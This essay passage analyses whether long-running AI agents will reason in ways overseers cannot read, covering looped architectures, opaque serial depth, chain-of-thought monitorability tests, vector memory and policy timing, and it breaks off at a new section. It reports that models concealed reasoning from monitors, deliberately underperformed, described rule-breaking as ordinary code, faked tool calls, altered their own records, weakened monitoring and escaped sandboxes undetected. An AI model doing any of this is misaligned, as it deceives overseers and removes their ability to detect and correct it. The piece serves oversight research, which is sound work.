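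The no-CoT horizon would have to double about every 105 days from September 2026 to reach a work-year by the start of 2030. It grew faster than that between GPT-5.5 and Astra, but it would have to sustain the 105-day doubling for more than three years. The measured trend therefore doesn't support year-long unwritten reasoning before 2030. Someone who expects it has to argue that the last few months predict future growth better than the seven years before them, or that companies will adopt something like neuralese.

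Reliable unwritten reasoning is further away still. With the ten imaginary benchmarks included, Astra's 80% horizon is about a minute and a half, a twelfth of its 50% horizon. At the central growth rate, the 80% horizon would reach a work-year in 2043.

Until 2026, written reasoning was becoming more important for long tasks. At the two older rates, the time horizon with writing grows about sevenfold a year and the one without writing about twofold, so the ratio between them should grow by a factor of about 3.5 every year. Astra reversed this trend, at least for now. In early 2026 the best horizons were about 12 hours with writing and three minutes without, a ratio of 240. By September they were about 40 hours and half an hour, a ratio of 80. The ratios mean little because METR's tasks are mostly software projects and the tasks used to measure the horizon without writing are mostly short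 questions, but the change in direction is probably real.

Unwritten reasoning could cause trouble long before it reaches a work-year. Ward and colleagues think three minutes of it may be enough for a model to decide whether to obey an instruction or whether it is being tested, though probably not to plan a long-term bid for power. They expected 25 minutes to allow much more subversion, and Astra may already have reached that level. An agent on a long project would also have many separate chances to think for half an hour without writing, although it is much less clear that it could combine these to complete a project with unreadable reasoning.

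## Are frontier models moving to reasoning that people cannot read?

Frontier models are moving toward reasoning that people cannot read, but there is no public evidence that any leading company has built one that does most of its reasoning in internal numbers, known as neuralese. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly runs some of its layers more than once before it produces each token, which would let it think further between tokens. It also writes shorter, more compressed reasoning than earlier models, and OpenAI finds it harder to monitor. OpenAI traces part of this change to training, so written reasoning could keep getting less useful for monitoring even if no company adopts neuralese.

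### From Coconut to looped models

In an ordinary model, any chain of reasoning too long for one forward pass has to go through written tokens, which carry about 17 bits each. The model can also use internal numbers it computed for earlier tokens, but these only move up through the layers. Layer 40 can use what layer 39 computed for an earlier token, but layer 1 can't. An unwritten chain of steps therefore can't be longer than the stack of layers, however long the text gets.

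Latent reasoning removes this limit by sending numbers from the last layer back to the first. The best-known early example is Coconut, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024. An ordinary model uses the numbers from its last layer to choose a token, then reads only that token back in. Coconut instead feeds all the numbers, thousands of them in a large model, straight into the first layer. After a number of these steps, it goes back to writing text. Meta tested it on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so the experiment showed only that the method could work.

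Researchers are still developing the idea. Redwood Research is especially concerned about scaled-up versions of the full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang and colleagues described in August 2026. This design can keep passing on unreadable numbers until the model's input is full.

A looped model, also called a looped Transformer or a model with recurrent depth, is a smaller change. It still produces a token at every step, but it runs the same layers several times first. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026 that runs its input through all 22 of its layers twice. This gives it the depth of a 44-layer model and takes about as much computation, but it saves memory by storing the weights for only 22 layers. A third loop improved the model a little more, but its developers decided that the gain wasn't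 worth the extra computation.

Some looped models vary the number of loops. In the Universal Transformer, a 2018 design, a small part of the network estimates after each loop whether to stop, so a hard token can get more loops than an easy one.

A model that loops a few times can do only a limited amount of hidden reasoning before it has to produce a token. With four loops, it can go four times as deep as it could without looping. A Coconut-style model can build each step on the unreadable result of the last one for thousands of steps, so its hidden reasoning can grow with the length of the task.

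Looped models store the numbers they compute for each token and use them when processing later tokens. The limit on the length of their hidden reasoning depends on whether the first loop on a new token can read what the last loop stored for earlier tokens. If it could, unreadable results would pass from token to token, and the hidden chain would grow with the length of the text, even with only two loops. This could happen, for example, if the loops shared one store. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing to save memory, but the model did worse, so they released a version with separate stores.

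### Calculating opaque serial depth

Opaque serial depth measures how long a chain of hidden reasoning can get. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind defined it in 2026 as the length of the longest path through a model's computation that never passes through something people can interpret.

Redwood Research turned this into a measure that a company can calculate before training a model. It mainly added rules for what counts as readable text. The tokens must come from a network that first learned to imitate human text, code or similar material. The company can't add new tokens that have no human meaning, blend several tokens into one, or train the network to use words as a code for its internal numbers. Reasoning that breaks any of these rules counts as hidden, even if it looks like text.

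For a standard Transformer, the depth is roughly:

layers × (4⌈log₂ w⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

Here w is the number of values the network passes between layers for each token, n is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because a single step can combine only two numbers. To add 4,096 numbers, a computer can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on for 12 rounds.

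A hypothetical model has 60 layers, passes 4,096 numbers between layers, and takes up to 65,536 tokens as input. Each layer adds 4 × 12 + 16 + 17 = 81 steps.

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
| --- | --- |
| 60 layers, run once per token | 4,860 |
| The same model, writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning | 4,860 |
| 30 layers, run twice | 4,860 |
| 60 layers, run twice | 9,720 |
| 60 layers, run four times | 19,440 |
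| 60 layers, run 32 times | 155,520 |
| 60 layers, with 1,000 Coconut-style steps | 4,860,000 |

Writing out reasoning doesn't add depth, because people can look at every token. Looping layers doesn't necessarily add any either, since running 30 layers twice gives the same depth as running 60 once. Widening the network from 4,096 numbers to 8,192 would add only 5%.

Redwood found no depth above 17,000 in any open model that reasons in text, and would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. Depth has barely grown in recent years because companies made models think longer by having them write more. Doubling depth by looping would equal years of ordinary growth.

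DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high on this measure only because it does long sequences of operations that each take very little compute, which Redwood considers a flaw in the definition. Redwood thinks the added depth of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, is a real but moderate concern. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, which refines a passage over several rounds instead of writing it word by word, also has high depth because it carries unreadable numbers from one round to the next. Google DeepMind's researchers can often work out what those numbers encode, but Redwood expects methods for doing this to become less effective as models get larger.

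### What OpenAI has said about Astra's design

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, the news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI had built the model with recurrent depth. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) notes that the report relied on an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development". Fortune (2026) said the technique applied to only part of the network. OpenAI was reportedly limiting its use of the technique to keep the written reasoning legible.

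Within hours, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He neither confirmed nor denied that Astra loops. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI pointed to the same statement. Raschka thinks looping is highly likely but notes that Pachocki's statement would also fit an ordinary model with twice as many layers as GPT-4. On 5 December, draganover still described Astra only as "reportedly" a looped Transformer.

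*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a LessWrong post from just before the release, makes the most detailed guess, which is three or four loops of a network shallower than GPT-4's. If GPT-4 were the 60-layer model in the table, Astra could be anywhere up to the row for two loops. The neuralese in AI 2027 would be near the bottom of the table.

### Was the alarm overdone?

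Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He worried mainly that companies would scale up hidden reasoning until models did almost all of their thinking that way, a fear quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which reposts a TechCrunch report. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, didn't know whether Astra itself was much harder to monitor, but worried that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively.

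Pachocki's figure doesn't rule this out. Greenblatt pointed out that Astra might have a "dial" that OpenAI had set low for now. To make an ordinary network deeper, a company has to add layers and train them, but it might be able to run a looped network more times with little or no extra training.

Published experiments suggest that turning up such a dial doesn't always work.

| Model | Parameters | Loops |
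| --- | --- | --- |
| Huginn, 2025 | 3.5 billion | 32 on average in training, up to 64 in use |
| Ouro, 2025 | 2.6 billion | 4 |
| Nanbeige4.2, July 2026 | 3 billion | 2 |
| Loopie, July 2026 | 20 billion | 2 |

Huginn could make good use of 64 loops, though it had seldom used that many in training. But in experiments by Fu and colleagues, simple looped models got worse between three and six loops, and their performance collapsed at nine. Loopie, the largest model in the table, uses only two, which suggests a small number is currently most efficient. Much of this comes from a literature summary that an AI model wrote for the LessWrong post's author, who knew of no direct test at the size of a frontier model.

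Raschka makes the best case that people overreacted. Looping adds computation before each token, as extra layers do, and may let a model write fewer reasoning tokens. Making a model bigger has the same effect, as when OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Luna to the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, and people don't treat that as a safety emergency. The LessWrong post agrees that a looped model is no more worrying than an ordinary model of equal depth, and speculates that it might be slightly easier to monitor, because reusing the same layers limits what they can do.

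Still, a factor of two in depth may have a large effect. In experiments on open models by the team that measured no-CoT time horizons, about 1.3 times as many layers were enough to double the horizon, though the team has little confidence in the exact number. At that rate, twice as many layers would make the horizon about six times as long. In AISI's September test, Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, 8.6 times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Extra depth could therefore account for much of the jump, but the match may be a coincidence. Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, not GPT-5.6 Sol, and repeating old layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

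Models seem to need more depth to escape detection than to solve mathematics problems. Joey Yudelson estimated that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage. The LessWrong post discusses a more specific danger, based on an incident in which AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents faked some of their tool calls, so the record of their actions was partly false. According to the post, twice GPT-4's depth is probably not enough for a model to plan such a deception robustly without writing anything down, but 10 or 20 times might be.

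Before the release, Greenblatt asked whether Astra was an unusually large jump in hidden reasoning, and it was. He also asked whether OpenAI could easily increase the depth of Astra or a successor, but OpenAI hasn't said. I think the alarm was too strong for Astra itself but was a reasonable warning about later models.

### What monitors could still see

OpenAI's tests found that Astra's written reasoning revealed substantially less than that of earlier models. In the Astra system card, OpenAI compared monitors that saw only the model's written reasoning, only its actions, or both. Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol from reasoning alone, and generally harder from reasoning and actions together. It was easier to monitor from actions alone, partly because in one test, where both models leaked confidential figures when told to, Astra hid the figures more clumsily.

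Most of the decline came from Astra more often producing very short or empty chains of thought. When both models wrote at length, the gap with Sol largely closed in several tests, but not in others. In one set of health questions, a hint changed Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed unrelated to the hint.

Astra also wrote much less reasoning when it was told that a monitor existed. OpenAI told it to break into a decoy server, and a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI mentioned such a monitor, Astra wrote no reasoning at all in some successful attacks, although nobody had asked it to hide anything. A monitor that could also see its actions still caught every attack.

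Deliberate underperformance was harder to catch, because a deliberate wrong answer looks the same as an accidental one. OpenAI asked both models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor reading the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

Long reasoning was much harder to hide. OpenAI had Astra secretly solve mathematics problems during a programming job, using problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve them, but a monitor with access to everything always detected it. One would expect this if Astra's depth is still limited, so that it can leave only short pieces of reasoning unwritten.

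The causes are only partly clear. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its written reasoning, which grew during reinforcement learning. Redwood thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause of Astra's lower monitorability. Both could be right, because control over written reasoning is only part of monitorability. OpenAI's November study linked some architectural changes to better reasoning without text, and also found that reinforcement learning and training on AI-written text can increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

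GPT-6.2 didn't reverse the trend. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, about two and a half months after the first card. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

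### Drift into shorthand

Written reasoning can also become unreadable without any change in architecture. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does not reward a model for writing full sentences, and short reasoning takes less compute. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* described the problem in October 2025.

Some of this is visible in the reasoning printed in OpenAI's Astra system card. GPT-5.5 begins one physics problem with "We need answer multiple choice", which leaves out small words but is easy to follow. AISI found that Astra's reasoning is more compressed than that of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's testers could generally understand it but came across more phrases whose meaning was unclear. They expect that someone who knew the context would understand some of these phrases but not all.

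AISI based this on single exchanges. It also has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning may become less legible in the later turns of a longer task. That would matter more for multi-year projects than the average legibility of short answers, but AISI couldn't complete its tests on agents.

Astra's wording can mislead even when it is easy to read. In one test, OpenAI set programming tasks that a model could pass only by breaking a rule. Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing the rule, while Astra often described the same workaround as a normal way of organising code. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment. A monitor could still miss the rule-breaking, and a check for gibberish would certainly miss it because the text is readable.

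People outside OpenAI may not see the reasoning at all. OpenAI gives users summaries instead of the raw text, and in AISI's tests of long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

Opaque serial depth doesn't capture any of this, because Redwood counts a chain of thought as text even if it becomes garbled during normal training. Redwood chose this rule partly because nobody can know before training how legible a model's reasoning will be. It also suspects that developers will find it easier to keep reasoning legible if depth stays low.

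There is some early support for that hope. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when reading its reasoning helps predict its output. This stage doesn't use a monitor, so the model isn't learning to fool one. The method improved monitorability in all three models it was tried on, which had become less monitorable in different ways, one of them through compressed reasoning. These were test models, however, so the method may not work as well on a frontier model that has drifted into shorthand during long reinforcement learning.

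### The case for a full shift

Looping doesn't settle whether companies will move fully to neuralese. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* (2025) discussed that question a year before the LessWrong post on Astra, which has the same author. Three considerations look different after Astra.

One argument for neuralese, that text throws away nearly all the information a network passes between its layers, overstates the loss. An ordinary model can still use many of the internal numbers it computed at earlier steps, though it can't start its next step from the results of its last layers. A looped model has the same limit, because it still outputs one token at the end of each step. If Astra does loop, that shows OpenAI found extra depth useful, but it doesn't show that OpenAI thinks text carries too little information.

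The main argument against neuralese has been that it is inefficient to train. An ordinary model can learn from an 8,000-token document in one pass, whereas Coconut-style recurrence at every token would take 8,000 passes in a row. A model with two loops needs only two passes, however long the document is. Looping therefore avoids most of the inefficiency, which may be why it reached a frontier model before Coconut-style recurrence did.

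That drawback matters less in reinforcement learning, where a model already has to produce its text one token at a time. The LessWrong post suggests that companies may now spend enough on reinforcement learning to make recurrent designs worthwhile. But OpenAI's recent improvements in pretraining loss show that it still has good reason to care about pretraining, where the drawback of full recurrence is greatest.

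Pretraining also favors natural language over neuralese, because human text gives a model a way to reason in words before anyone trains it to solve problems. No comparable collection of human thoughts exists in the form of internal numbers, so a model has to learn what to put in them through further training. Astra fits this argument, because it still writes out its reasoning on hard problems and performs better than any earlier OpenAI model. The drift into shorthand shows that pretraining's influence can weaken, but shorthand still consists of words that people can partly decode.

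Astra makes further modest increases in depth more likely, since they save memory and need no new training method. It is weaker evidence for a jump to full neuralese, which would still have to overcome the training inefficiency that looping avoids.

### When do forecasters expect it?

AI 2027 forecast that better techniques would make neuralese worthwhile by April 2027. With about four months to go, OpenAI's frontier models are at most one doubling of depth above GPT-4, whereas 1,000 steps of neuralese would be about ten doublings. But a new model with a different architecture could make the whole jump in one step.

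Predictions also depend on how much hidden reasoning counts as a shift. Fabien Roger proposed a definition for the question *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?* A system counts as relying on text if information never goes through more than 100,000 operations in a row without becoming words or pieces of words. By Roger's count, which uses bigger steps than Redwood's, one forward pass of GPT-3 is about 400 operations, so a model could loop through such a network 250 times per token and still count as relying on text.

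The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks this is far too generous. He has been asking specialists in circuit complexity, the study of what computations of limited depth can do, whether capping a model's depth makes it safe. So far they agree that a cap helps only if it is very low, and Irving thinks a cap in the hundreds of layers is effectively no limit. Under Roger's definition, a prediction that models will rely on text until 2030 could be correct even if those models did much of their thinking between words.

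Forecasts about monitoring are more consistent and mostly pessimistic. In its May 2026 report, which drew on interviews with 25 experts, AISI warned that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode unless someone intervened. By December, Taylor and colleagues had found that some of those foundations had weakened faster than expected. Pachocki wrote in September that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse for reasons that don't depend on architecture. Mowshowitz thinks it has already lost most of its value where it matters, or soon will. OpenAI is less pessimistic about today's models, but says that similar declines in future generations would soon make it much less confident that its current monitors could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

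## Would an AI that can work for years be unreadable?

An AI that could work for years would not have to be unreadable. Today's models must write more down as their reasoning gets longer, so long projects should leave more text to inspect. But some methods that could make agents better at long projects, such as more reinforcement learning and memory that isn't stored in words, would also make their work harder to follow. The two halves of the forecast are therefore loosely linked, and how closely depends heavily on what "unreadable" means.

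### Why longer work should leave more text

One argument against a link between long projects and unreadable reasoning is that an ordinary Transformer needs written text as working memory. It can carry a long chain of reasoning only through that text, so harder tasks should force it to write more. Korbak and colleagues call this the externalised reasoning property, which also requires that people can understand the text. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, made the same point in its January 2026 *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

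Without writing anything down, GPT-6 Astra solves half of the math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. If the same limit applied to other work, an agent would have to write something down at least 3,000 times during a 2,000-hour project. The number would be much higher, because the agent would need to succeed at each step far more than half the time.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) turns this into a two-step argument that a model is safe. The developer shows that the model can't do anything dangerous without its chain of thought, then shows that a monitor would detect any danger that the chain of thought makes possible.

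However, the argument depends on how hard the misbehaviour is, which may have little to do with how hard the project is. An agent that spends a year building payroll software has to write a great deal, but it could decide to skip one security check with very little thought. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning, but they expect that some won't, especially as people trust AI with more high-stakes tasks. A long project also gives an agent more chances to do harm that takes little thought. To catch it, an overseer has to rely on the model's tendency to think in writing even when it doesn't need to, which Korbak and colleagues don't consider robust.

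### Testing the argument with hints

In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues tested whether models can still hide what influenced them when using that influence takes some work. Dhoot describes the experiment in *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* and repeats it on 11 models from six families.

The models answered multiple-choice science questions, some with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. A simple hint stated that answer. A complex hint had to be decoded, for example by numbering the letters from A = 0 and working out (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, and the hint points to C.

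Emmons and colleagues tested only Google's Gemini models, which often followed simple hints without mentioning them. When given a complex hint, the models chose the hinted answer about as rarely as they did with no hint, and when they did follow the hint, they decoded it in their written reasoning.

Dhoot found the same pattern. With simple hints, the rate at which models followed the hint without mentioning it rose by 3 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model, and GPT-5.5 had the largest increase. Complex hints raised the rate by at most 5 points. This fits the necessity argument, but the experiment can't show whether a model ignored a complex hint because it couldn't decode it or because it was less inclined to cheat. It also doesn't test whether the written reasoning would stay legible.

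To measure how much each model needed to write, Dhoot compared its accuracy at decoding hints in two conditions:

decode-necessity = accuracy with a chain of thought − accuracy when forced to answer at once

Most of the models needed to write out their work to multiply large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did not. A developer who relies on this need therefore has to test for it again in every new model. More encouragingly, models usually wrote out their decoding even when they didn't need to. No model hid it more than 30% of the time on any task. Dhoot warns that this openness is a choice and could disappear if developers trained models against monitors.

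Since then, the range of tasks that force a model to write has shrunk, most obviously with Astra. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is also harder to monitor than earlier versions. Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI's Pachocki, who co-wrote the 2025 position paper with Korbak, told reporters in September that models' thoughts would keep getting harder to monitor.

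Complicated misbehaviour still seems harder to hide than simple misbehaviour. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. But the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

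OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* also found that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. One reader of Dhoot's post concluded that having models think for longer would be a safer way to improve AI than making them bigger. That would favour long projects in which models write out their reasoning, but companies are currently both making models bigger and having them think for longer.

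### What reinforcement learning rewards

The best-known argument for a link between long projects and unreadable reasoning is that agents would learn to do such projects mainly through reinforcement learning. Few people have written down everything they thought during a year of work, so models can't learn much of this thinking by imitation. A company would have to let agents attempt long tasks and reward the attempts that succeed.

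Such a reward doesn't keep the reasoning clear, so the drift into shorthand could continue. A company might also penalise long reasoning to save computing power, which Korbak and colleagues warn could lead a model to skip important steps. Reasoning could become harder to read without anyone intending it. OpenAI told Axios, which published Mills's article, that it hadn't intended Astra to write out its reasoning less often.

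Monitoring can also become less effective through use. Suppose a company reads the chain of thought to find training tasks on which models cheat, and then fixes those tasks. The remaining cheating is the kind that didn't show up in the text. After several rounds, the company may have selected for models that cheat without writing about it, even though it never penalised a model for what it wrote.

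OpenAI's earlier evaluation found no meaningful loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale leading companies then used. But by November 2026, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write, and concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

Developers can counteract the drift toward unreadable reasoning. The extra training stage that Bakker and Anwar tested helped monitors predict unsafe answers, even in models whose reasoning nobody had degraded. But a company would have to keep spending money to correct the drift, and its competitors might not.

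### Memory that lasts for months

Memory is the most direct link between unreadable reasoning and long projects, because an agent that finishes in an hour hardly needs memory. Suppose an agent writes 50 million tokens during a one-year project but can read only one million at a time. For most of the project, it has to work from notes, which leave things out.

Today's agents keep such notes in text. Jordan Taylor, lead author of AISI's *Loss of Oversight*, writes that future systems might instead use vector memory, which stores lists of the network's internal numbers. Between working sessions, they might also keep updating their weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

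A person can search a text file, correct mistakes or delete lines. A vector file might hold far more detail, but a person can't read it to see what the agent believes about the project. Weight updates cause a further problem, because the agent running in October would no longer be the model the company tested in January.

However, text is easier to hand over to a new model than vectors are. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two and a half months after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a three-year project would outlast about 14 models. A new model can read its predecessor's notes, but it probably couldn't use the predecessor's vectors without some kind of translation. A company that wanted to switch suppliers or put a person in charge would also need readable notes.

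### Agents that talk to each other

Large projects would probably involve many agents. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats the messages between them as a separate source of evidence, alongside internal activations, written reasoning and external actions.

These messages are currently text, but copies of the same model could in principle exchange internal numbers instead, since they all use those numbers in the same way. Even if they keep using text, agents rewarded for a shared result have no reason to make their messages readable to outsiders, and might develop abbreviations only they understand. A harmful plan could also be spread across 20 agents, so that a monitor reading any one agent's record would see nothing odd.

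The risk of unreadable reasoning is greatest when one company runs thousands of copies of one model, as in AI 2027. Agents from different developers have no common internal language, so they would probably have to communicate in words.

### More text than anyone can read

Clear text can also go unread because there is too much of it. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 2,500 hours to read the 50 million tokens in the example above, which is longer than the work-year the project represents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes this problem in today's agents, which produce actions and outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them. Mills reports that one researcher who analysed how an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face said agents generate too much activity for people to realistically monitor without more AI.

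OpenAI already uses an AI monitor to read its agents' work. According to miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, the monitor covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, including all the reasoning, and passes only problematic cases to people. It checks each session within 30 minutes after the session ends. A session that lasted for weeks would need checks along the way, because harm could otherwise be done long before the review.

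Even a good monitor produces many false alarms on a long project. *Monitoring Monitorability* scores monitors by multiplying the share of bad behaviour they catch by the share of innocent behaviour they correctly pass. A monitor that gets 99% on each measure scores 0.98. If an agent takes 100,000 steps and ten are harmful, this monitor will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 1,000 harmless steps. At 15 minutes per flag, a person would need about 250 hours to check them. A company might accept that for one project, but it would be tempted to check fewer flags if it were running thousands.

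*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) predicts much the same, arguing that review is unlikely to keep up with AI output and that growing trust will reduce scrutiny. It adds that if AI systems help write the monitors and logging systems, they could attack oversight itself. According to 凤凰网科技, agents at OpenAI have already tried to alter their own records and weaken monitoring, though their written reasoning still showed what they were doing.

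On the other side, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that AI systems leave logs, chains of thought and internal data that make their work easier to audit than the same work by people. A company can also monitor an agent continuously, which human staff wouldn't accept. Even if an agent's record of a three-year project is too long to read, the agent could still be more transparent than a human team doing the same project, because an investigator can search the record after something goes wrong.

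### How likely are these changes?

Taylor and colleagues list more than twenty ways oversight could degrade, including changes to written reasoning, memory and models' ability to recognise tests. They judge many of these likely and potentially severe. They use "likely" to mean a 55% to 75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research and development. A problem of the highest severity would substantially compromise a source of evidence with no clear fallback.

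The ratings have no calendar date, so they can't be used directly as a forecast for 2030. These changes would have about a year to happen before AI took over AI research if that happened in 2027, and about six years if it happened in 2032. A forecaster who expects fast progress might therefore expect less time for new kinds of memory to spread, unless AIs doing the research develop them quickly, as they do in AI 2027.

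Each rating also covers only one source of evidence. If written reasoning became useless, an overseer could still watch the AI's actions. The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether that would be enough to prevent harm, and about whether latent reasoning will take over. AISI adds that the pressures could compound, and that some losses could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the relevant properties.

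### What could an overseer still learn?

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability by what an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence reveal. By that definition, an overseer can partly monitor a project even if nobody can read the agent's reasoning. How much the overseer can learn depends mostly on what connects one piece of work to the next.

Suppose an agent spends a work-year building an appointment system for a hospital. It thinks without writing for stretches that would each take a human up to 20 minutes, and after each one it saves its code and updates its plan and notes. It starts the next stretch from those files alone. The year contains about 6,000 such stretches, and the thinking inside each one is hidden.

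The overseer can still see when the design changed, what reason the agent gave and which tests had just failed. They can also give the files to another company's model and ask it to carry on. If the second model does about as well, the files probably contain most of what matters. If it keeps getting stuck on decisions the first agent found easy, the notes may be missing something.

The overseer can't tell whether the stated reasons are the real ones. The agent could also weaken the login code within a single stretch of work. A scheme that takes months would be harder to hide, because no unwritten thoughts carry over from one stretch to the next. The agent would have to disguise the scheme in its files or work it out again each time. Working it out again is possible, since a model with a consistent hidden goal might keep reaching the same conclusion from the same files.

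Now suppose the agent keeps its plans in vector memory, exchanges vectors with its copies and writes down only the code. The overseer can still test the software, inspect the code and list every payment the agent made and every outside server it contacted. They can also ask the agent to explain its work, but they have no notes to check its answer against. Simple tools that look for warning signs in a network's internal numbers are starting to appear in some products, but Taylor considers more advanced tools too immature for broad safety-critical use. If a change in March made something harmful possible in November, the overseer might not find out before then.

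Actions alone reveal least when the same action could be innocent or harmful. An agent might switch off a slow test to save time or to hide a fault, and the log would look the same. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail in this situation, when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

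### Combining the two forecasts

The chance that both halves of the forecast come true is:

P(both) = P(long projects) × P(unreadable reasoning, given long projects)

Multiplying the two forecasts gives the probability that both happen only if they are independent. The table uses the invented figures from the start, 60% for multi-year projects and 50% for unreadable reasoning by the end of 2030, and varies how strongly the two are linked.

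| Assumed link | Unreadable, if agents can do long projects | Both | Unreadable, if they can't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Long projects encourage hidden reasoning | 70% | 42% | 20% |
| Long projects encourage written reasoning | 30% | 18% | 80% |

The last column follows from the others and is a useful check on them. Few people who accept the necessity argument would also give unreadable reasoning an 80% chance in a world without long projects, so they should probably lower their overall 50% instead. If there were an 80% chance that one system combined both, given that both had happened, the 42% would fall to 34%.

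The definition of "unreadable" can affect the forecast even more than the link between long projects and unreadable reasoning. If "unreadable" means only that some steps are hidden, unreadable reasoning might be 95% likely given long projects, for a joint chance of 57%. If it means a year of hidden thought, those figures might fall to 10% and 6%. Two forecasters who agree on every technical question could therefore give very different answers.

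Dates need the same care, because the joint claim comes true only when the later of the two does. These figures are also invented:

| By the end of | Long projects | Unreadable reasoning | Both, if independent | Both, with the closest possible link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | 30% | 20% | 6% | 20% |
| 2029 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| 2030 | 60% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 2031 | 70% | 60% | 42% | 60% |
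| 2032 | 75% | 70% | 53% | 70% |

Multi-year projects reach even odds in 2029 and unreadable reasoning in 2030, but the chance of both depends on how closely the two are linked. If they are independent, the chance of both is 15% in 2029, not 50%, and doesn't reach 50% until 2032. It reaches 50% in 2030 only if the link is as close as it can be.

The measured trends put the dates much further apart. At recent rates, agents would reach even odds of completing a one-year project in September 2028, but they couldn't do a work-year of reasoning without writing it down until about 2038. Longer projects alone wouldn't produce a year of hidden reasoning, so anyone who expects that before 2030 also has to expect a change in how models reason or remember.

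## How should policy respond when the dates are disputed?

Governments and companies don't have to agree on a date before they act, because some measures take little effort and would help whether capable agents arrive in 2027 or 2030. One example is publishing how much a model can work out without writing out its reasoning. A pause is harder to justify without a near date, since its drawbacks start on the first day. But the people arguing over a pause also disagree about whether companies can make powerful AI safe, and a better forecast wouldn't settle that.

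### How a date becomes an argument

Dates matter to policy because measures take time to put in place:

latest start = arrival date − lead time

A measure that takes two years had to start by mid-2026 to be ready for mid-2028, but it can start as late as mid-2028 if it is not needed until mid-2030.

When the date is uncertain, the cost of waiting depends on how long the measure takes. These forecasts are invented:

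| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone who expects AI soon | 40% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| A sceptic | 5% | 5% | 10% | 80% |

A measure that takes two years to prepare will be ready at the end of 2028 if work starts at the end of 2026. The person who expects AI soon gives it a 40% chance of being in time, and the sceptic gives it 90%. Waiting a year for better evidence lowers both estimates by 10 percentage points, to 30% and 80%, even though the two disagree completely about 2027.

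If a measure takes only a few weeks, waiting a year to start it lowers the chance that it will be ready in time by 5 percentage points on the sceptic's forecast and 40 on the other person's. The dispute about 2027 therefore matters most for quick measures, especially expensive ones. Sceptics have at least as much reason as anyone to start slow measures, because they think those will probably be ready in time.

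Experts at a July 2025 workshop on automating AI research reached a similar position. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that they disagreed widely about how likely an intelligence explosion was, but broadly agreed that it was possible and worth preparing for now.

### How long do the measures take?

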